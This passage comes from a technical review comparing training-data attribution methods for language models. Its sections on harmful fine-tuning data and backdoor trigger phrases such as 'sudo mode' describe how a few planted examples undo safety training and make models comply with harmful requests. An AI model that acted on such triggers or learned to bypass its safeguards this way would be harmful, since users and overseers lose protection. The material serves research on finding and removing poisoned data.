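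### What agreement cannot show

Neither Schoenegger and Roth nor Kim and colleagues retrained models to find out which examples mattered, so a low correlation between RepSim and gradients could mean that RepSim was wrong, the gradients were wrong, or both. Kachler and colleagues report that hidden-state similarity reproduced the gradient rankings of Qwen3-4B less well than every gradient method they tried, including those run on smaller Qwen3 models. However, they used gradient cosine similarity to produce the reference ranking, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

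In the invented-function experiments, BM25 disagreed with the other methods and was right. It reliably found the documents that taught each function because they contain the function's unusual name, while TRAK's success rate fell to almost zero once the training data included look-alike lines. In Schoenegger and Roth's instruction data, however, the words that BM25 matched were often part of a template. We therefore need to know what the data contain before we can treat a method's disagreement with the others as evidence against it.

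### Similarity as a pre-filter

Researchers also use similarity shortlists with language models, as Lin and colleagues did with image generators, and compute gradient scores only for the documents on the list. The shortlist only has to include the influential examples, since the gradient method later distinguishes the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

Schoenegger and Roth recommend a filter from the same family as the main method, but their measures don't directly test filtering. Suppose that, out of 1,000 documents, the ten with the highest gradient scores are all among the 100 most similar to the query. Suppose also that the two rankings are otherwise unrelated. A shortlist of the 100 most similar documents would keep all ten, but pairwise accuracy would be only about 51%, because few random pairs include one of those ten.

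In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) tested how many of the most influential training examples a nearest-neighbour filter keeps. They fine-tuned BERT on about 390,000 sentence pairs and computed influence functions over its top layers for the full training set. The 50,000 examples nearest to the query by final hidden state, 13% of the data, contained almost 60% of the most influential examples. The nearest 5,000, or 1.3%, contained 20%. The filter did far better than chance, but the shorter shortlist missed most of the examples that influence functions ranked highest.

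The shortlists did better when tested by retraining. Guo and colleagues took shortlists of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, removed up to 100 of those that influence functions ranked highest in each, and retrained the model. The query's loss changed about as much as when they searched the full training set. Either many examples had similar effects, so missing some mattered little, or the full ranking was itself unreliable. They tested only ten queries, so they could also have missed a moderate difference. A short list of influential examples can therefore be useful even if it is far from complete.

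Searching the full data took more than two hours per query, compared with about 15 minutes for a shortlist of 10,000. Cutting the shortlist to 1,000 saved only four more minutes, because most of the remaining time was spent estimating the effect of the Hessian. It therefore makes sense to keep the shortlist long when computation allows.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used a variant of BM25, which scores passages by shared words, to choose 10,000 candidates per query, and warns that this "significantly biases the results". If two queries lead to different influential passages, the cause may be the filter rather than the model. The filter also removes passages that influence an answer through an abstract connection without sharing its words, and these were among the most interesting cases. A hidden-state filter could miss such passages too if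 the model represents them differently from the query.

Processing many queries together can avoid the need for filtering. A training document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one can compute it once, compare it with the stored gradients of hundreds of queries, and then discard it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compresses the query gradients to make this feasible, with negligible error in the scores. The method suits a planned set of queries but not a user who asks one question at a time.

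A gradient filter that uses a smaller model follows Schoenegger and Roth's advice but saves less time. In Kachler and colleagues' tests, replacing the 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter model roughly halved the time.

Anyone who filters by similarity can estimate how many high-scoring documents the filter missed by computing gradient scores for a random sample of the excluded documents. Suppose the filter keeps 10,000 of a million documents, and the gradient method picks the best 100 of those. If 5 of 5,000 randomly chosen excluded documents score higher than the lowest-scoring of the 100, about 990 of all the excluded documents probably do. The filter would then have missed most of the documents that the gradient method ranks highest.

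## Can similarity find the training examples behind a class or a harmful behaviour?

Similarity is good at finding training examples that share a query's label, whether the label is an emotion, a trigger phrase or simply "harmful". On language models, it has often done this far better than influence functions. It does much worse when the training data also contain harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. A shared label doesn't prove that an example influenced the model. In one experiment that removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the models, removing RepSim's choices left them less safe than removing LESS's, even where RepSim had found the harmful examples more accurately.

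### Tests without retraining

Hanawa and colleagues introduced the class-based tests in 2020. They studied explanations of the form "this is a cat because it resembles these earlier cats" and proposed three minimal requirements for any score that produces them.

The model randomisation test compares a trained network's rankings with those of a randomly initialised one. A high correlation means that the score depends little on what the network learned. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later ran this test on BERT. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly merged a dataset's classes into two and trained a network on the merged labels. If cats and frogs both became class A, for example, the top-ranked example for a cat must still be another cat.

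The reason for using the two class tests is that people tend to ignore an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, and "this is a cat because that was a dog" looks like a mistake. A score that passes the tests gives explanations that users find plausible, but it may not find the examples that influenced the model.

Hanawa and colleagues used small models, with at most 2.2 million parameters, and six datasets of images, text and tabular data. The table shows average success rates.

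| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of final hidden states | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product of final hidden states | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence functions, with cosine | 0.779 | 0.659 |

The averages cover slightly different sets of models, so small gaps between them mean little. Final hidden states were hardly better than raw inputs at finding the subclass, perhaps because training on merged labels does little to keep cats and frogs apart in a network's last layer. Joining the hidden states of all layers raised the subclass score to 0.738. But this version failed the randomisation test because its rankings on handwritten digits had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with those from an untrained network.

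Gradient cosine's near-perfect class score is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate the classes, because the gradient contains the label through the prediction error. With a logistic regression that classified only 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, gradient cosine still always retrieved an image from the class the model had predicted. Hidden states don't include the label, so their cosine scores well only if the network has learned to separate the classes. It scored 0.78 with a small CIFAR-10 network that was 72% accurate, and 1.00 with a larger one that was 89% accurate.

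### Why long vectors win

Influence functions and gradient dot products did badly for the same reason as hidden-state dot products. One can write all three as φ(q) · φ(z), where φ is the hidden state, the gradient, or the gradient multiplied by H^(−1/2). Suppose that a is a training example from the right class and b one from the wrong class. Then b is certain to outrank a if

‖φ(a)‖ < ‖φ(b)‖ cos(φ(q), φ(b))

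If b's vector is 20 times as long as a's, a cosine just above 0.05 is enough for a's dot product with b to exceed its dot product with itself. On CIFAR-10, few examples had such long gradients, but influence functions and gradient dot products picked only these, often the same few for queries from different classes.

Replacing the dot product with the cosine improved influence functions much more on some datasets than on others. With small networks, their class score rose from 0.09 to 0.82 on handwritten digits and from 0.24 to 1.00 on news articles. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, which is little better than guessing among ten classes. The estimate of H may explain the low CIFAR-10 score, because gradient cosine, which omits H, scored 0.99 with the same network.

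These results support using cosine to find examples relevant to a particular query. Long gradients may still be informative, since influence functions also ranked examples with long gradients highly in the BERT removal tests and did about as well as similarity.

### Harmful answers, emotions and triggers

Li and colleagues ran label-based tests on larger language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. For the first task, they mixed 20 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, into sets of 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions. Even among 230 ordinary instructions, the 20 harmful examples were enough to undo Llama 2's safety training. The share of harmful test requests that it answered rose from 0.24% to 90.48%, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone.

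They then used each harmful test answer as a query to rank the training examples. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked training example was harmful, and coverage is the share of the 20 harmful examples that appeared in the top 20. LiSSA, like DataInf, approximates influence functions. These are the percentages for the mixture with 8% harmful data, where random ranking would score about 8% on both measures.

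| Method | Llama 2, accuracy | Llama 2, coverage | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 97.7 | 51.3 | 96.0 | 16.1 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.1 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| LiSSA | 0.3 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| DataInf | 7.3 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

RepSim's first result was almost always harmful, but its top 20 contained about ten harmful examples with Llama 2 and only about three with Mistral. One good match may be enough for a user who wants to know what kind of data contributed to an answer, but removing the harmful examples from the dataset would take many queries or a long manual review.

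The influence methods were often wrong, and their top matches could be unrelated to the query. For an answer on how to commit insider trading, RepSim's top match was a guide to identity theft. DataInf's was advice on recycling paper, and the other two influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

In the second task, the labels were five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, or ten types of arithmetic problem. RepSim's accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 100%. The influence methods reached 94% to 99% on arithmetic, where problems of the same type share a template and differ in their numbers, but only 27% to 44% on emotions.

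The third task used backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The correct matches were training examples with the same phrase as the query. With five phrases and Llama 2, RepSim had 100% accuracy and 91.3% coverage, while no influence method exceeded 42.6% accuracy or 26.9% coverage. A keyword search would probably have done well too, because the phrase comes at the end of the request and many of the answers begin in a way that matches it.

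### Why did influence functions fail?

Li and colleagues offer three explanations, the first of which concerns the Hessian, H. Practitioners make H invertible by adding a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. Li and colleagues argue that H has low rank in a model fine-tuned with LoRA, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. The damped inverse is then close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, so the curvature correction has almost no effect.

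The curvature correction disappears only if the damping λ is large compared with the curvature in the directions where training gradients mostly lie. Low rank alone doesn't ensure this, because those are the few curved directions. In a direction with curvature μ, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/(μ + λ). This factor is 1/λ where μ is 0, but eleven times smaller where μ is 10λ. LiSSA still scored almost exactly the same as the plain dot product, so the correction had little effect in these runs, whatever the reason.

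The second explanation is that fine-tuned models may not have converged. The accuracy of gradient methods varied between checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third explanation is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on ordinary data did (0.13), but only the harmful data made it unsafe. However, influence functions multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues measured a distance of about 0.18 between the two fine-tuned models, which is what perpendicular changes would produce (√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18). The harmful data therefore seem to have moved the parameters in a different direction from the ordinary data, which a gradient can detect.

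The same group's next paper, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), points to a simpler cause, the use of dot products. It reports what share of the top ten results were harmful when each method was used to search a larger instruction set for harmful examples. With Llama 2, influence functions scored 0.001 and TracIn 0.035, but a normalised version of TracIn scored 0.635 and LESS, which uses cosine similarity, scored 0.904. Normalising did not solve the backdoor task, where neither normalised TracIn nor LESS exceeded 0.13 with this model.

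The paper's own method, RepT, was nearly perfect on both tasks. It concatenates the hidden state of the last prompt token with the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first answer token, then compares the combined vectors by cosine. The gradient adds some of the error information that similarity lacks, but it may contribute very little. For example, if the hidden states have norm 10 and the gradients have norm 1, the gradient can change the cosine by at most about 0.02. The baselines did not include RepSim, so the results don't show whether the gradient helped.

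### Did the planted examples cause the behaviour?

Li and colleagues call the harmful training examples "intuitively influential" and treat them as the correct answers. This is well supported for the group as a whole, because Llama 2 became unsafe only when the data included them. But attribution methods score individual examples, and the 20 harmful ones probably have much the same effect on the model, so removing any one of them would probably change little. The label also doesn't show whether a harmful example that closely resembles the query matters more than one about an unrelated crime.

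The assumption is weaker for the other two tasks. A sentence labelled "sad" can affect how the model classifies an angry one by shifting the boundary between the two emotions. Training examples with a different trigger phrase still teach the model to comply with harmful requests, but retrieving them counts as an error in the test. RepSim's high scores therefore don't establish that it found the influential examples, and influence functions may have found some of them despite scoring low.

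In one check that involved training, Li and colleagues pooled each method's top-ranked examples across all the validation queries for the emotion, sentence and arithmetic tasks, then fine-tuned new models on each pool and measured their accuracy. On the emotion and sentence tasks, RepSim's pools gave higher accuracy than the influence methods' pools. On arithmetic, all the pools gave about the same accuracy as the full training set.

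This shows that RepSim chose good training examples, but it does not answer the objection, because any set that covers every class with typical examples should work well, whether or not those examples shaped the original model's answers. Influence functions that keep selecting the same few outliers would produce a small, unbalanced pool and a poor model. The comparison also has no randomly chosen pool, and it leaves out harmful data and backdoors, where the natural test would have been to remove the top-ranked examples.

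*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a label can miss influential examples. The study involved retraining GPT-2-style models on controlled splits of their training data to study grammar and factual knowledge. The examples that three gradient methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but some lacked the property being studied. A label-based test would count these as mistakes.

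A more modest use of such tests is to rule methods out. *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrases each training example, uses the paraphrase as the query, and checks whether the original has the most similar gradient. It treats this as a necessary condition for reliable influence rankings. Failing the test may reveal a problem with a gradient method, but passing it is little evidence for a similarity method, because developers train embedding models to place paraphrases close together.

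### Adding refusals to the data

Harmful examples are easy to find when nothing else in the data looks like them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder. The benchmark avoids the retraining that the LDS requires and tests attribution methods on practical uses: choosing training data, tracing facts and filtering out unsafe examples. In each case, a method scores the training set, a fixed rule selects a subset, and the benchmark evaluates either the subset or a model trained on it. The fine-tuned models are public, so others can test new methods without repeating the training.

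For the filtering task, the training data combined 10,000 ordinary conversations with 66 to 97 unsafe examples from one of three collections. The queries were 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same collection, and each training example's final score was its average score across these queries. In a second version, the data also contained 66 to 121 safe answers, such as refusals, to harmful requests. Developers often include such examples to make models safer, so a filter should keep them.

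The measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of examples so far that are unsafe, and recall is the share of all unsafe examples found so far. The area is roughly the average precision at the positions of the unsafe examples. If three unsafe examples are at positions 1, 2 and 6, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.83. If refusals push them down to positions 2, 4 and 9, the average falls to 0.44. A random ranking would get less than 0.01 in this task because unsafe examples are rare.

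The table gives the AUPRC for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three collections. The bottom three rows are for safety classifiers, which score each text without using the fine-tuned model or the queries.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
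| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |

When the data contained no refusals, RepSim outperformed every classifier. It had an advantage, because the queries came from the same collection as the unsafe examples, while the ordinary conversations came from elsewhere, so it may partly have been matching examples by source. When the data included refusals, RepSim's score fell by about two-fifths, to well below the scores of the two best classifiers, which hardly changed. It still had the highest average score among the attribution methods.

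A refusal and a compliant answer can follow nearly the same request, so similarity has trouble telling them apart. In principle, gradients should do better, because the two answers push the model in different directions. On one of the three collections, XSTest, gradient cosine beat RepSim on all three models Jiao and colleagues tested, for instance by 0.703 to 0.638 on Llama 3.1 8B. But gradient methods also ranked many refusals as unsafe, which fits the evidence that gradients depend heavily on an answer's form.

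A good classifier is therefore the safer choice when the only goal is to remove unsafe text from a dataset. Attribution is more useful when no classifier exists for the behaviour, or when the goal is to explain what a particular model did.

*DATE-LM* also supports using cosine similarity. Gradient cosine had a higher average than the gradient dot product for all three models, with and without refusals. On the two one-billion-parameter models, it also beat EK-FAC and DataInf, which correct for curvature but use a dot product, so normalising helped more there than approximating the Hessian.

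The task is easier than real attribution because the queries pair each harmful request with an unsafe answer from the collection, not with the fine-tuned model's own answer. When Jiao and colleagues used the actual unsafe answers of Pythia 1B, one of the smaller models, LESS's AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than chance, and the other gradient methods did equally badly. The researchers blame noisy gradients. They did not report RepSim's results with the model's own answers.

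### Removing the examples and retraining

Using the version without refusals, Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained. The language model GPT-4o judged the answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that received the worst safety rating, averaged here over the three collections.

| Removed before training | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
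|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 46.0 | 62.2 |
| Top 30 by RepSim | 38.0 | 42.2 | 61.1 |
| Top 30 by WildGuard | 45.1 | 44.2 | 57.3 |
| Top 30 by LESS | 35.1 | 37.1 | 50.0 |
| All unsafe examples | 33.3 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim's AUPRC of 0.989 implies that nearly all of the 30 examples it selected for removal were unsafe, yet removing them barely made the model safer. LESS had a much lower AUPRC, but removing the 30 examples it selected made the model as safe, on average, as one trained without any unsafe examples.

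These figures are noisy. On JailbreakBench, one of the three collections, removing the examples RepSim selected raised the rate of unsafe answers for Llama 3.1 8B from 60% to 74%, which is hard to explain as a real effect of deleting unsafe data. The percentages are consistent with only 10 or 30 test requests per collection, each answered five times. Still, removing LESS's selections led to fewer unsafe answers than removing RepSim's in all nine combinations of model and collection, which is unlikely to be chance.

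RepSim was better than LESS at finding examples labelled unsafe but worse at changing the model's behaviour, and nobody has established why. RepSim may select unsafe examples that resemble one another, so the model can still learn the same behaviour from the rest. LESS may prefer examples that taught the model more, including some not labelled unsafe.

Gradient scores don't always do well in retraining tests either. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions with EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic outputs. Removing up to 10% of the data and retraining from scratch cut toxicity by at most 10%.

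### Replacing the query with a direction

A single query contains much besides the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examines an answer that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

Their alternative is to attribute to a direction v in the model's hidden states that represents a trait such as "evil". If a(q) is the hidden state for a query q at the chosen layer, then v · a(q) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence estimates how a training example z changes this number. Up to sign, the score is

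∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This method is an influence function that uses the trait's strength instead of the query's loss. For the revenge answer, it identified training data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two scores that take less compute by dropping H and other terms from the formula. Vector Filter is v · a(z), which is representation similarity with v in place of the query's hidden state. Projection Difference subtracts the hidden state for the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. The difference is zero if the model would already have given the training answer and so had nothing to learn from it. The subtraction thus plays much the same role as the prediction error in the last-layer formula.

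The researchers compared these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They mixed normal answers with an equal number of bad ones, which were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to maths problems. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate its answers for evil or sycophancy. This removal test doesn't assume that every bad answer is influential. Some bad answers mattered much more than others. Training only on the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture.

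On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best at removing the evil trait from all four datasets. The scores that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful content is close to the trait itself. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where wrong sums don't resemble the evil trait even if training on many of them makes a model worse. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice, and with Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods.

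Vector Filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The researchers did not test ordinary RepSim, so it isn't clear how much better similarity works with a direction than with a query.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method tested, although all the evil scores were low.

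## Can similarity find the documents that taught a model a fact?

Similarity often finds documents that state a fact, especially when they share words with the query, but deleting those documents may not make the model forget the fact. Similarity does badly when the training data also contain text that resembles the query but doesn't state the fact, such as lines in the same form or articles on the same subject.

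In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular factual claim. To create facts with known sources, they fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted a training sentence as a correct match for a query if it stated the same fact.

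The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct example, averaged over the queries. If the first correct examples for three queries are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. On the Wikipedia facts, similarity between the model's internal vectors had an MRR of 0.64, compared with 0.49 for TracIn and 0.78 for BM25. On invented facts about invented entities, similarity and TracIn both scored close to 1. The scores for similarity and TracIn are inflated because both methods ranked only the correct examples and up to 300 others instead of the whole training set.

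The similarity method worked best with vectors from the model's embedding layer, averaged over all tokens. At that layer, the model has not yet combined a word with its context, so the score mostly measures shared vocabulary. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success came from matching words.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

A model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that states it, or infer it from one that states he was born in Honolulu. Akyürek and colleagues give this example and note that their labels mostly cover direct statements. A sentence can also state a fact without teaching it, because the model had already learned it or would have learned it from other sentences. Park and colleagues define fact tracing as finding the examples that cause a model to generate a fact, but the benchmark they used measures only whether a method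 retrieves texts that express it.

Yu and colleagues measured the difference by retraining a small version of mT5 on the Wikipedia data. They chose 50 facts that the fine-tuned model had learned and deleted all 11,522 training examples that state any of them. This lowered average accuracy on the 50 questions about these facts by only 9 percentage points, from 86% for models retrained on the full data. Deleting the same number of examples chosen by the influence-function method EK-FAC lowered accuracy by 30 points. An improved version of EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points, although it selected only 28% of the examples that state the facts.

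Many of the examples EK-FAC found seem to have taught the model how to answer a type of question. Deleting the examples that the improved version selected also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts with the same relations, but hardly affected accuracy on facts with unrelated relations. The mT5 model was also pre-trained on Wikipedia, which may explain why it could answer correctly without the sentences that state the facts.

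That experiment did not include RepSim, but Jiao and colleagues ran a smaller one that did, using facts from the same source. With Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim's top 50 included 37% of the examples that state a fact, while the top 50 from LESS, a gradient method, included only 4%. The researchers then deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. It got 40% of the facts right without RepSim's choices and 29% without LESS's, so removing LESS's choices had the larger effect even though LESS had found far fewer of the examples that state a fact.

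*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports a similar split for an eight-billion-parameter model and its pre-training data. Its gradient method, TrackStar, beat earlier gradient methods at finding both passages that entail a fact and passages that change the model's prediction, but BM25 was still better at finding the first kind. The paper also found that the two goals align more closely as models improve, so results from small models may exaggerate the difference.

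### Replacing the answers

Jiao and colleagues argue that word matching does well on older fact-tracing data because the supporting examples repeat the query's wording. For their *DATE-LM* benchmark, they therefore taught models false facts. They chose 20 answers, such as Microsoft and Italy, and replaced each with its own fixed wrong answer in half of the training examples where it appeared. One altered example says that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training examples.

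The queries were held-out questions to which the fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer in all five attempts. One model completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The task is to find the altered examples with the same substitution, such as the one about caciocavallo. These share few words with the query apart from the wrong answer, and none of them is about Ferrero, so the test measures how well a method traces a learned habit of substitution.

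Recall@50 is the share of the correct examples that appear in the top 50. Each substitution has about 62 altered examples on average, and with that many, even a perfect ranking would have a recall of only 0.81. The table also shows how often retrained models still gave the wrong answer after the researchers deleted each method's top ten examples per entity (lower is better).

| Method | Recall@50, Pythia 1B | Recall@50, Llama 3.2 1B | Recall@50, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong after deletion, Pythia 1B | Wrong after deletion, Llama 3.2 1B | Wrong after deletion, Llama 3.1 8B |
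|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 13% | 28% | 20% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 16% | 15% | – |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 16% | 19% | – |
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 18% | 22% | 27% |

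Jiao and colleagues class RepSim as a baseline and write that data attribution "consistently outperforms baselines". This is true of gradient cosine, which had higher recall and MRR than RepSim on all three models. But its lead in recall shrank from 0.117 on Pythia to 0.001 on Llama 3.1 8B, where its MRR was 0.970 and RepSim's was 0.965. The other gradient methods didn't consistently beat RepSim. On Llama 3.2 1B, RepSim had higher recall than the gradient dot product, EK-FAC and DataInf, and on Llama 3.1 8B it did much better than LESS.

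RepSim's largest deficit, on Pythia, is also the least certain because it rests on at most about 25 queries. The held-out set had roughly 275 questions, and Pythia gave the planted answer to only 9% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B gave it to 44%, or about 120. RepSim's good results on Llama may partly reflect similarity between answer words rather than subjects. RepSim takes its vector from the end of each example, where the answer is, so two examples that both end in "Canada" could get similar vectors whatever their subject.

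On Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim and gradient cosine found nearly the same share of altered examples. But when the model was retrained without RepSim's top ten examples, it still gave the wrong answer in 20% of cases, compared with 1% for gradient cosine's top ten. On Llama 3.2 1B, deleting RepSim's choices was the least effective of all the methods tested, while on Pythia the two methods tied. The error rate started at 100% for every query because the researchers selected questions to which the original model always gave the planted wrong answer. Some of the drop would therefore probably happen in any retrained model, and without random deletions for comparison, only the differences between methods are informative.

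### From one document to fifty

The functions f7 and g7 come from the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026. The benchmark changes one property of the training data at a time. The main experiments teach 50 invented functions to Qwen3.5-4B, using between one and 50 documents for each function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The version with distractors adds one look-alike line for each document, such as the line about g7.

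A second task teaches rules for sorting objects. One rule sends suitcases with a red strap to a queue called Birch and other suitcases to one called Cedar. Each document lists eight worked cases and states the rule. The queries use a different word for the object, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that no document contains.

If a fact has N documents, Recall@N is the share of them that appear in the top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. RepSim scored low throughout.

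| Documents per fact | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.09 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sorting rules | – | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Without distractors, RepSim ranked a supporting document for a function above a randomly chosen other document 62% of the time, which is better than chance. When distractors made up half of the documents, this fell to 33%. If RepSim still ranked the real documents among themselves as before, a supporting document must have outranked a random distractor only about 5% of the time. Most distractors have a different value from the one the query asks for, so RepSim seems to have ranked nearly any line in the query's format above the supporting documents.

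Yu and colleagues conclude that final representations alone lack useful attribution signals, but their RepSim uses only the last token's state in the final layer. They did not try averages over all tokens, earlier layers or separate embedding models. An embedding model would read the function's name as ordinary text and might match it. Fine-tuning also damaged the models whose states RepSim compared. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% in the function model the researchers checked, and to 19.7% in the one trained with distractors.

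### Evidence in a few tokens

A document in the function task has about 240 tokens, and only a few of them tie the function to its value. The rest are headings, code and explanations that would be much the same in a document about any other function. A single vector for the whole document mostly reflects this shared material. With last-token pooling, the link between f7 and v7 affects the score only if the model still represents that link at the last token. With mean pooling, the tokens that state the link supply only a few of the roughly 240 vectors being averaged.

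Gradient methods also lose the evidence when they average over a document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five tokens in the right document each score 5 for a query, while all other tokens, in every document, have random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right document's average is about 0.10, while the averages of irrelevant documents vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.065. About 13% of the irrelevant documents, or roughly 300 out of 2,450, would score higher than the right one. If we average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the right document ranks first because it gets about 3.7, while the others get about 2.1 with little variation.

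Yu and colleagues fixed the gradient scores in this way and also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the log-odds loss, which keeps the gradient large for tokens the model already predicts confidently. Both changes were necessary in the hardest setting they examined closely, with 50 documents per function plus distractors. There, the gradient dot product's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, to 0.35 with the new loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. The table gives the average recall over different numbers of documents per fact.

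| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Gradient dot product, whole document | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| EK-FAC, whole document | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gradient dot product, repaired | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, repaired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Before the repair, the gradient dot product was no better than RepSim. Document length explains part of the gradient dot product's problem with distractors. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so the few that match the query make up a large share of its average score. With the log-odds loss, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the gradient dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85, even without selecting the top tokens.

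Token selection helps less when the evidence is spread out. In the Wikipedia retraining experiment, the new loss made every gradient method's deletions more damaging, but keeping only the top ten tokens raised or lowered the effect by at most six points. A user also has to choose how many tokens to keep, usually without known sources to check the choice against.

The same fix might work for similarity if one compared every query token with every document token and kept only the closest matches. Yu and colleagues did not test this, and it would require storing a vector for each token. It also might not remove the look-alike lines, because their tokens match the query's almost one for one.

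### The right topic without the answer

A document can also mislead by covering the right subject without containing the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests for this with FakeWiki, a collection built from 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, each with five short questions. The collection also includes paraphrases of the articles and new documents written around the same answers, both of which count as correct sources. Its "anti-documents" keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions.

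They trained nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on this collection but not on the questions. They then asked the models the questions and searched for the source of each answer. Recall@10 here is the percentage of queries with at least one correct source in the top ten, so it is more lenient than the recall in *DATE-LM*.

The researchers used the plain questions and four altered versions of them. In one version, they swapped many of the words for unrelated ones and told the model what the new words stood for. In the other three, they put the question in a role-play scenario, surrounded it with filler, or asked it indirectly. The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from the published results. BGE and Contriever are embedding models built for search.

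| Method | Plain | Swapped words | Role play | Filler | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, question and answer | 54 | 13 | 37 | 36 | 11 |
| Sentence-BERT, answer only | 18 | 39 | 18 | 25 | 9 |
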